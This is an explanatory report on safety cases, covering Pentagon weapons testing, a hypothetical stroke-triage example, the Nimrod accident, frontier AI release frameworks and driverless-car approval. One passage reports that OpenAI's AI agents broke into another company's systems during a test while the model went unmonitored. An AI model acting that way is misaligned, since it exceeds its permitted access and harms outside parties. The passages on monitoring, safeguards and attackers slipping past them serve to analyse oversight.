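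The GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but limited how widely and how closely the office could oversee testing. The officers who assess individual weapons said they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. The office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, among other areas. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

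The officers warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A unit can often plan around a known weakness, such as a drone losing its signal near a certain type of jammer, but it may discover an unrecorded one in combat. Independent testing can therefore support a decision to field an imperfect weapon early, because troops then know what to expect.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews with staff who had lost colleagues and taken on extra work, and who had reasons to defend the office. The GAO identifies no weapon that reached troops with a defect because of the cuts, although a year is a short time for one to come to light. Neither the GAO nor Breaking Defense reports that any weapon arrived sooner, which leaves a similar gap in Hegseth's case. In June 2026, following questions from Congress, the test office was still analysing whether its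 staffing matched its workload.

Faster procurement may also let some weapons escape the office's oversight. The Pentagon has a faster route for developing and fielding new systems, called the middle tier of acquisition, and the officers feared that the armed services could use it to avoid some operational tests. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes, as well as classified ones. Hegseth's order was aimed at work that the law does not require, and the new AI board can waive only requirements that the law does not set, so neither could remove a duty set by law. The office would still need enough staff to carry it out.

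## How a safety case is built and how it fails

A 94% detection rate could be excellent for one use and dangerous for another, so a reviewer judging a test result has to know what the system is for, what happens when it fails and who would notice. A safety case combines these facts with the test results in a single argument.

### Two notations

A safety case starts with a top claim about the system and its use, along with the context, such as the place, the users and the equipment. The top claim is then divided into sub-claims that are easier to check, with an explanation of why they are together enough to establish it. The division continues until evidence, such as a test result, can support each remaining claim directly.

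Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram in one of two common notations, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses CAE, where "argument" means the rule that connects a claim with the evidence or sub-claims below it. GSN has different names for similar parts.

| Part | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
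| Statement that the authors want to establish | Goal | Claim |
| Reasoning that connects the statements | Strategy | Argument |
| Test result, record or analysis | Solution | Evidence |
| Conditions under which the statement holds | Context | Usually part of the claim's wording |

GSN also has symbols for assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond that marks a claim nobody has supported yet. The diamond lets a reviewer see at a glance where the argument is unfinished.

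### A safety case for stroke software

Suppose a hospital group buys software that checks brain scans for strokes caused by a large blocked artery. Radiologists normally read scans in order of arrival. The software moves the scans it flags to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The group has two newer scanners at its main hospital and an older one at a small branch hospital. Each year it scans 6,000 adults with suspected strokes, of whom 600 have such a blockage. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

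The top claim is that the software is acceptably safe for reordering scans of adults from these three scanners, as long as a radiologist reads every scan. The hazard analysis finds three main hazards:

- The software misses a stroke, and the patient waits longer than before because flagged scans jump ahead.
- False alarms push other urgent patients back.
- The software stops working, and staff take its silence to mean that there are no strokes.

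The group's doctors also have to define "acceptably safe". They set a limit of two patients a year whose stroke the software misses and who then wait over 30 minutes for a radiologist, and a separate limit on false alarms. The case has four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags at least 90% of strokes | 400 scans with a stroke, which the developers had never seen | 376 flagged, or 94% (91–96%) |
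| It flags no more than 10% of other scans | 2,000 scans without a stroke, also unseen | 160 flagged, or 8% (7–9%) |
| Radiologists open at least 98% of unflagged scans within 30 minutes | A 12-week trial in the hospitals | 1,139 of 1,150, or 99% (98.3–99.5%) |
| Staff get a warning within two minutes if the software stops | 50 deliberate shutdowns | All 50 warnings arrived |

The first and third sub-claims are linked by the reasoning that a missed stroke mainly does harm if the scan also waits. If the software only just met both requirements, it would miss 60 strokes a year, and about one of those patients (2%) would wait too long. At the rates in the tests, a patient with a missed stroke would wait too long about once every three years. The calculation assumes that scans with missed strokes wait no longer than other unflagged scans. That assumption would be wrong if the software did worse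 at night, when fewer radiologists are working.

The fourth sub-claim has the weakest evidence. By the rule of three, 50 successes with no failures give 95% confidence only that the warning fails less than 6% of the time.

A careful reviewer would also divide the results by scanner. Suppose 60 of the 400 stroke scans came from the older scanner at the branch, and the software flagged 48 of them, or 80% (interval 68–88%). The first sub-claim is then false for one of the three scanners, even though the overall rate passes. The group could ask the developer to retrain the model on more scans from the branch, or narrow the top claim to the newer scanners, where the software flagged 96% of strokes.

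### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for producing such evidence about learned components. It includes template arguments in GSN for developers to fill in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which developers carry out while they build the component. They return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

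In stage one, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. At this point they state the requirement without reference to machine learning. For the stroke software, it might be that patients with a blocked artery reach a radiologist in time. Other parts of the system can reduce some of what the component must do, as the radiologists do here, but engineers also have to allow for people trusting the software too much.

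Stage two turns this into measurable requirements, such as flagging 90% of strokes. These must cover robustness as well as performance, so the model should still work when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for example because the patient's head is tilted. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single accuracy figure, because some errors matter more than others. Mistaking a 40 mph sign for 30 mph, for example, is less dangerous than mistaking it for 70 mph. Experts then check, by review or simulation, whether a component that met the requirements would keep the system safe.

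Stage three concerns the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is rarely possible. A system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction would need data for 16,856 combinations, so developers have to record which are missing and explain why the gaps are tolerable. Accuracy depends heavily on the labels. In one study of eye scans, a model's error rate fell by 30% when three specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. The data can also be unbalanced. In the training data for a DeepMind model that detects kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male.

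The developers divide the data into three sets. They train the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second. They never see the third, which is for verification.

In stage four, the developers train the model, choose between candidates and log their reasons. In stage five, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the model fail on the verification data, concentrating on difficult but realistic cases. They may also use mathematical proof, although the results can be hard to interpret. For example, a proof that a network gives the same answer when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how well it works in rain. In stage six, engineers install the component in the real system and test it there. This stage includes the 12-week trial and the deliberate shutdowns.

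AMLAS covers only the learned component, and its template includes the assumption that engineers allocated the right safety requirements to that component. If they underrated a hazard, as Boeing did with MCAS, a developer could complete all six stages and still build the component to the wrong requirement. The method is also laborious. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence produced by the process. A team short of time may be tempted to treat these as forms to fill in.

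### The BIG Argument

Habli and colleagues place AMLAS inside a larger structure, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument. Its top level is an argument that using the system is ethically acceptable. The second level is a safety argument for the whole system, including the people who work with it, and the third is an argument for each AI model. AMLAS supplies the argument for models trained for one purpose, and a separate module covers general-purpose models.

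The ethical argument covers benefit, harm, human autonomy and how fairly the system distributes all three. It includes the claim that no group bears risk without benefit. If the hospital group excludes the older scanner from the stroke software, the claim about detection becomes true but this one becomes false. Patients at the branch would wait behind every flagged scan from the main hospital, including false alarms, and would never move to the front. An argument about the model alone would not reveal this problem, which a separate queue for the branch would avoid.

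The system argument has to reflect how people really work. In intensive care, nurses sometimes give an urgent drug with the doctor's agreement before the doctor has written the prescription. Software that required an electronic prescription first would follow the official procedure but could delay treatment. Engineers can also add safeguards around a model, such as a monitor that blocks violent commands from an AI system that stabilises a drone. Safeguards are harder to add to the stroke software, because nobody knows the right answer for a new scan until someone reads it.

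At important points in a safety case, authors add a separate argument for their confidence, such as why they believe they have found all the hazards. A broad argument like this can catch more mistakes than a narrow one, but it takes longer to write and review.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Authors can follow all these templates and still overlook a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires them to search for defeaters and record what they did about each one. It also calls for deductive reasoning, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Authors often need to add a side claim to meet this standard. In the stroke case, it would be that missed strokes wait no longer than other unflagged scans.

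*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as the 80% detection rate at the branch. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the hospital labelled its test scans from the radiologists' original reports, any scan on which they overlooked a stroke would be labelled as stroke-free, and the software would get credit for missing the stroke too.

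Investigators try to refute or confirm each defeater. If they can do neither, the claim stays unsupported, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Some doubts will always remain, and someone has to accept them explicitly before the case is complete. Many of these doubts concern conditions the developer doesn't control, such as a hospital later changing its scanner settings, and monitoring the system in use is one way to manage them.

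The aim is to search for objections thoroughly enough to persuade everyone involved that none of those remaining would overturn the conclusion. Nobody can prove that a search was thorough enough, which is one reason people want a number for how confident they should be.

### Why confidence figures can mislead

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. Multiplying these figures gives about 60% confidence that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰), but this is correct only if the doubts are independent. If the claims can only be false together, because of a shared problem such as bad labels, the figure is 95%. If at most one claim can be false, it is 50%. The reviewer cannot tell from the individual figures alone where in this range the answer lies.

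The result also depends on how the authors divide the argument. If they merge the ten claims into five and the reviewer is again 95% confident in each, the product rises to 77%, although the evidence is the same. A hazard the authors forgot does not lower the product.

Counting defeaters avoids multiplication but has a similar weakness. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. A team that finds 12 defeaters and resolves 10 scores 10|12. A team that searches less thoroughly, finds three easy ones and resolves them all gets a perfect-looking 3|3.

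*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results when safety engineers use it. Proponents of such methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment or a comparison with past cases. Assurance 2.0 uses probabilities to judge whether evidence is strong enough, but then relies on deductive reasoning and a search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument). This makes the final judgement less precise, but a reviewer can see which doubts someone has accepted.

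### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The fault was mechanical and did not involve software. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

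BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The executive summary of the Haddon-Cave review, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

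The fire risk was hazard 73 on the list, but BAE Systems never assessed it properly. The company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and number 73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team approved the work without reading it carefully and later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The review says this should have been a "wake up call".

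Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because part of it came from before engineers installed the permanent refuelling equipment around 1989 and before the air force began using the aircraft more intensively in the late 1990s.

He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That judgement is unusually well founded for one made in hindsight, because the actual safety case already listed the hazard and its authors only had to investigate it.

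In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing its safety case, and that few even knew it existed. He criticised military safety cases in general for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He warned that GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, could give "false comfort". An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies left them to consultants, and that auditors checked the paperwork instead of the trains.

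Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended shorter ones, which the organisation that runs the equipment would write with help from its operators. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would set out to manage risks instead of assuming safety.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks the problem lies in the method itself. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, examined safety cases when many people were recommending them for the US offshore oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Leveson (2014) summarised her case against them in a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and she believes that reviewers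 have the same confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, agrees that keeping this bias out of a safety case is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

She also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument a company might make, and asks whether they just accept the ones that sound good. She expected the approach to leave American industry without adequate oversight because the US had so few inspectors. It had about 60 for 3,500 offshore installations, while Norway had about 100 highly qualified staff checking 105.

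Leveson would prefer regulators to prescribe the analysis, and argues that a company that must follow a set process cannot ignore negative evidence or choose which information to present. But Boeing followed the required process for MCAS and still left out the test pilot's ten-second response. One engineer replied on the list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, that some companies submit the same material for the same equipment under both safety-case and prescriptive rules, and that he saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that the type of regulation may matter less than who checks the work.

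Wilkinson, who helped to regulate British offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem. He thinks a strong regulator should counter it by challenging every case, and that Leveson paid too little attention to this. He also considers the Nimrod a poor example because its safety case regime was seriously flawed. But the Nimrod team had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which approved the work without reading the reports. An independent reviewer is useful only if it has enough time and expertise to find problems and the power to withhold approval.

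Another response is to record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that advocates of Assurance 2.0 recommend building counter-cases, in which someone argues that a claim is false. This gives at least one person a reason to look for problems. It works less well if the people writing the safety case choose the defeaters, since they can list the ones they already know how to answer.

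Regularly revising a safety case gives reviewers evidence that its authors could not select in advance. For example, the authors might predict that the stroke software will miss 36 strokes a year. If the hospital finds 30 missed strokes in the first three months, the authors have to explain the difference or withdraw the claim. The hospital can make this comparison only if it looks for missed strokes systematically and someone reopens the safety case whenever the software or a scanner changes.

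### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson's 2011 paper stated that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her. The data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain's safety case regime started, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced.

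The main study he cites in favour of safety cases is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that they improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits and drawbacks, so it cannot show how many accidents safety cases prevented.

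Comparisons between countries and industries also leave it unclear whether safety cases improve safety, because they mix the effect of regulation with differences in technology, wealth and culture. Britain has a good record on workplace safety, but Leveson points out that this record predates safety cases by at least a century. She also notes that civil aviation is among the safest industries and relies on prescriptive rules.

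Major accidents are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. The expected number of disasters over 20 years would fall from two to one. Even if safety cases had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no more than one disaster in that time. Minor injuries are more common, but counting them does not help much because they correlate poorly with the risk of a disaster.

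It would be easier to test whether safety cases help people find faults than whether they reduce accidents. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of designs, give some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without the structured argument, and count how many faults each group found.

### Writing the case under a deadline

A safety case is most useful while engineers can still change the design. If they write it at the end, any serious defeater threatens the launch, and the people who judge the defeater are often the ones who promised the launch date. The safety engineer Tim Kelly calls one result the "apologetic safety case", whose authors avoid uncomfortable truths so that nobody has to consider a redesign they cannot afford (Haddon-Cave lists it among seven traps). A column in Communications of the ACM argues that testing and verification after the fact cannot provide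 enough assurance for complex software.

The Nimrod was an extreme example because it entered service in 1969, more than 30 years before anyone wrote its safety case. A serious finding could have meant grounding or modifying aircraft that the air force was using heavily. The ministry was also short of money, and its logistics organisation was trying to cut output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2006, according to the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. BAE Systems rushed its part of the safety case.

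Suppose the stroke software's developer discovers the problem with the older scanner three weeks before launch. At the start of the project, it could easily have added more of the branch's scans to the training data. Now it has to retrain the model and test it on new scans, because it has seen which of the original 60 the model failed on and might fix only those failures. The branch sees about 90 strokes a year, so collecting another 60 scans would take eight months unless the hospital has unused ones in its archive. Retesting on the original 60 would take an afternoon, but a pass would be much weaker evidence that the model works on the older scanner.

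The developer could argue instead that the 80% rate hardly matters, since radiologists open almost all unflagged scans within 30 minutes. This may be true, because the overall risk is still within the limit the doctors set, provided that scans from the branch wait no longer than the others. But nobody would have questioned the 90% requirement if the software had passed, and a team that examines its requirements only after failing them will usually find a reason to relax them. Someone without a stake in the launch date should decide whether the argument holds. In the meantime, the group could launch on time at the main hospital and give the branch its own queue.

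## Safety cases and release decisions for general-purpose AI models

The stroke software performs one task, so its safety case could specify the patients, the scanners and the staff. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a discharge letter, write control software for a power grid or explain how a virus spreads. Its developer has to decide whether to release it without knowing what people will use it for, usually while rivals are preparing their own models.

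### Who can argue what

Hazard analysis normally starts from a system's intended use. For general-purpose models, developers also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for doing so as immature and finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A model's capabilities also depend on how users phrase their requests and which tools they connect it to. The operating domain may therefore include every permitted use by anyone with an account.

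The company that deploys a general-purpose model often did not build it. Suppose a grid operator uses a model to draft switching instructions, the steps by which engineers disconnect a power line for repair. The operator can argue that a wrong instruction would do little harm, because conventional software blocks any step that would cut off a hospital. The developer can't make that argument because it knows nothing about that software. But the operator has not seen the training data and may be unable to stop the developer from changing the model, so only the developer can argue that the model stays the same between updates, or that it will refuse to help a stranger make a weapon.

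A deployer could build on the developer's safety argument if the developer supplied one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that customers would benefit from a "component" safety case for the model, but that developers do not supply them. Until they do, the deployer's best argument is one that relies on a safeguard that works however badly the model behaves, such as the blocking software. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records has no equally simple safeguard, because someone would have to reread the records to find what the summary left out.

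### The 2024 proposal

Much of the later work starts from a proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, had begun to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on what to test and which safeguards to add as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers also produce a safety case for each model, showing that they had followed their framework and why following it made the model safe enough. One team would write the case and another would review it before management decided on release.

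For models with limited abilities, the developer can argue inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case.

| Part | Content of the sketch |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account |
| Objective | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people |
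| Argument | The model crosses none of a set of "red lines", which are abilities that could make such an event possible |
| Evidence | Experts' advice on the red lines, test results, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how far better tools and prompts could improve the model |

The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, after which the developer would need a new case. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient.

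The weakest step in arguing that a model lacks an ability is inferring that nobody can elicit it because the testers could not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers can also miss abilities through simple omissions. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

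Being confident that a model crosses none of the red lines is also far from enough to show that it meets the objective. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the model crosses none of them, and that the risk is zero if the developer is right. To meet the objective, the chance of a disaster if the developer is wrong must be below 1 in 100,000 per year. None of the listed evidence would show that the chance is that low.

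Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research to the degree that would trigger stricter requirements, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. In September OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the company's two thresholds for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

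The developer of such a model has to argue that safeguards make harm unlikely enough. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with an attack, and account checks, the model's training to refuse and a filter on its answers each stop 90% of them. About one person gets through if the three safeguards fail independently, but 100 do if whatever defeats one safeguard defeats them all. A safeguards case therefore depends heavily on evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons. Attackers also keep looking for methods that the testers did not try, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) offers no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt. Developers can also argue that monitoring would reveal harmful behaviour early enough to stop it.

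### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that this line of work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that it mostly assesses whether a finished model is safe to release. An airliner is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues want the safety argument to begin before training. For biological weapons, it would cover what the training data contained, what later training did to discourage dangerous answers, what risk remained, and who accepted it.

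Feakins and colleagues also object to hazard lists that include only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that pursues a badly specified goal is hazardous before it causes damage on that scale. In one published safety case about cyberattacks, they found that the claim that a system "poses no risk" of a novel attack rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. The same kind of argument is the weak step in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, since someone has to explain why other people would fail where the testers did. Without such reasoning, Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

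Buhl and colleagues did mention that developers in some industries start a safety case before building the system and update it throughout its life, so part of the disagreement is about emphasis. How much the early stages can contribute also depends on how well developers can predict the results of training. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that filtering the training data can prevent a model from learning some complex scientific subjects, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. This supports starting the safety case early for weapons risks, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised.

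Barrett and colleagues propose that the people who approve a release sign a statement that they understand enough to decide. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but an AI system can now write much of the document, and executives have less time to study it. Assessors would test whether the decision-makers can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument, and predict what would happen if conditions changed. In the statement, the decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

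Such a test might have helped at Boeing, whose chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor. But there is little evidence for the method. Barrett and colleagues tried it in a role-play about an invented robot manufacturer that wanted an AI system to write its code, and nobody took the tests they devised for decision-makers.

More fundamentally, Ziosi and colleagues argue that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and that the method loses value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of, and may give false reassurance about it. Every other way of approving a release has the same limitation, so this is a better argument against trusting a safety case too much than against writing one. Speed is also a problem, because a safety case that took half a year to write and review could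 describe a model that few people still used. OpenAI reviews its reports on its most capable models every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

### Frameworks that depend on competitors

Developers base their release decisions mainly on their safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases, but only for particular risks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

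A clause in the 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The promise to stay more protective would prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a careless rival's level, but it would still allow OpenAI to weaken them.

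Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to staying in line with these stronger recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, permits weaker safeguards if a competitor is careless.

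Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is partly right, since a pause by one company does not stop the others. But every developer can use it, and each decides for itself whether its rivals are careless enough to justify an exception. It also encourages companies to judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then climb without anyone noticing. If each of five successive releases is 20% riskier than the one before, no single increase looks large, but the last release is about 2.5 times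 as risky as the original model.

### Testing time and pauses

Public evidence of shortened testing is limited. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly cut its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI says it changed its methods because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has built automated tests that can keep up with these updates, and supplements them with in-depth expert reviews. Automation can make a short test as thorough as a long one if the tests measure the right thing, but OpenAI says its automated tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities and that the slower expert work validates them.

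In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving the tests. It then lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval probably made each round better, but it also let a model change for longer between evaluations.

Developers have also slowed down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, its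 chief scientist said, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing costs. This gives some idea of how much a developer saves by not monitoring a model it assumes is harmless.

The company also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was therefore still settling its safeguards when a model approached that level, which is a bad time to decide how strict they should be. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

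At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for all developers. The difference suggests roughly how much less a company will do voluntarily than it thinks all developers should do.

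### State laws

Legislation can narrow that gap by binding competitors at the same time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company covered, so a company that weighed only the fine against the cost of delay would often choose to pay the fine.

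OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the Californian law. The document covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Before release, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that judgement. Such a record is the core of a safety case, although OpenAI assesses its own argument.

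None of these duties requires a developer to get an authority's approval before releasing a model. A developer could also weaken its safeguards without violating its published framework, if the framework contains a clause allowing this in response to competitors' actions.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its framework will miss weaknesses in the framework. The frameworks also change quickly. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an annual auditor would first have to establish which version applied to each release.

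## Approving driverless vehicles

Carmakers in the United States, like AI developers there, can release a product without an authority's prior approval. They certify their own cars against federal safety standards, whereas Europe, Japan and many other markets require type approval. Both systems were developed for cars with human drivers, and regulators are now adapting them to driverless cars.

| Route | What the maker submits | Who judges it | When |
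|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | A statement that the car meets all applicable standards | The maker, although NHTSA can demand the evidence | Before sale; NHTSA checks later, if at all |
| US exemption | An application arguing that the car is as safe overall as one that meets the standards | NHTSA, after public comment | Before commercial use |
| Type approval under the new UN rules | A safety management system, a safety case and test results | A national approval authority | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards |
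| British authorisation | Evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally | The government | Before use, with continuing duties |

### Zoox's exemption

The American standards cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but not how well software drives. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, expects the agency to develop the first standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration, according to Carrier Management (2026). Until then, a robotaxi based on an ordinary car can meet every standard however badly it drives, as long as it keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Removing them creates a legal problem even before the vehicle goes on the road.

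Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no controls for a driver. Zoox self-certified the vehicle in 2022. NHTSA opened an inquiry, and the two sides were deadlocked for about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. Zoox gave way in June 2025. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA read them as requiring hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors.

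Sixty days later, NHTSA (2025) let Zoox run a demonstration service under 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep any fares. It could operate only 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with the agency. In San Francisco it had to stay on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, and it could not drive anywhere in heavy rain, thick fog or strong wind. A trained remote assistant had to be ready to stop any vehicle. Zoox had one business day to report a crash or injury, and five to report a vehicle that had blocked a lane for more than two minutes. It also had to cover or remove any label saying that the vehicle met all the federal standards.

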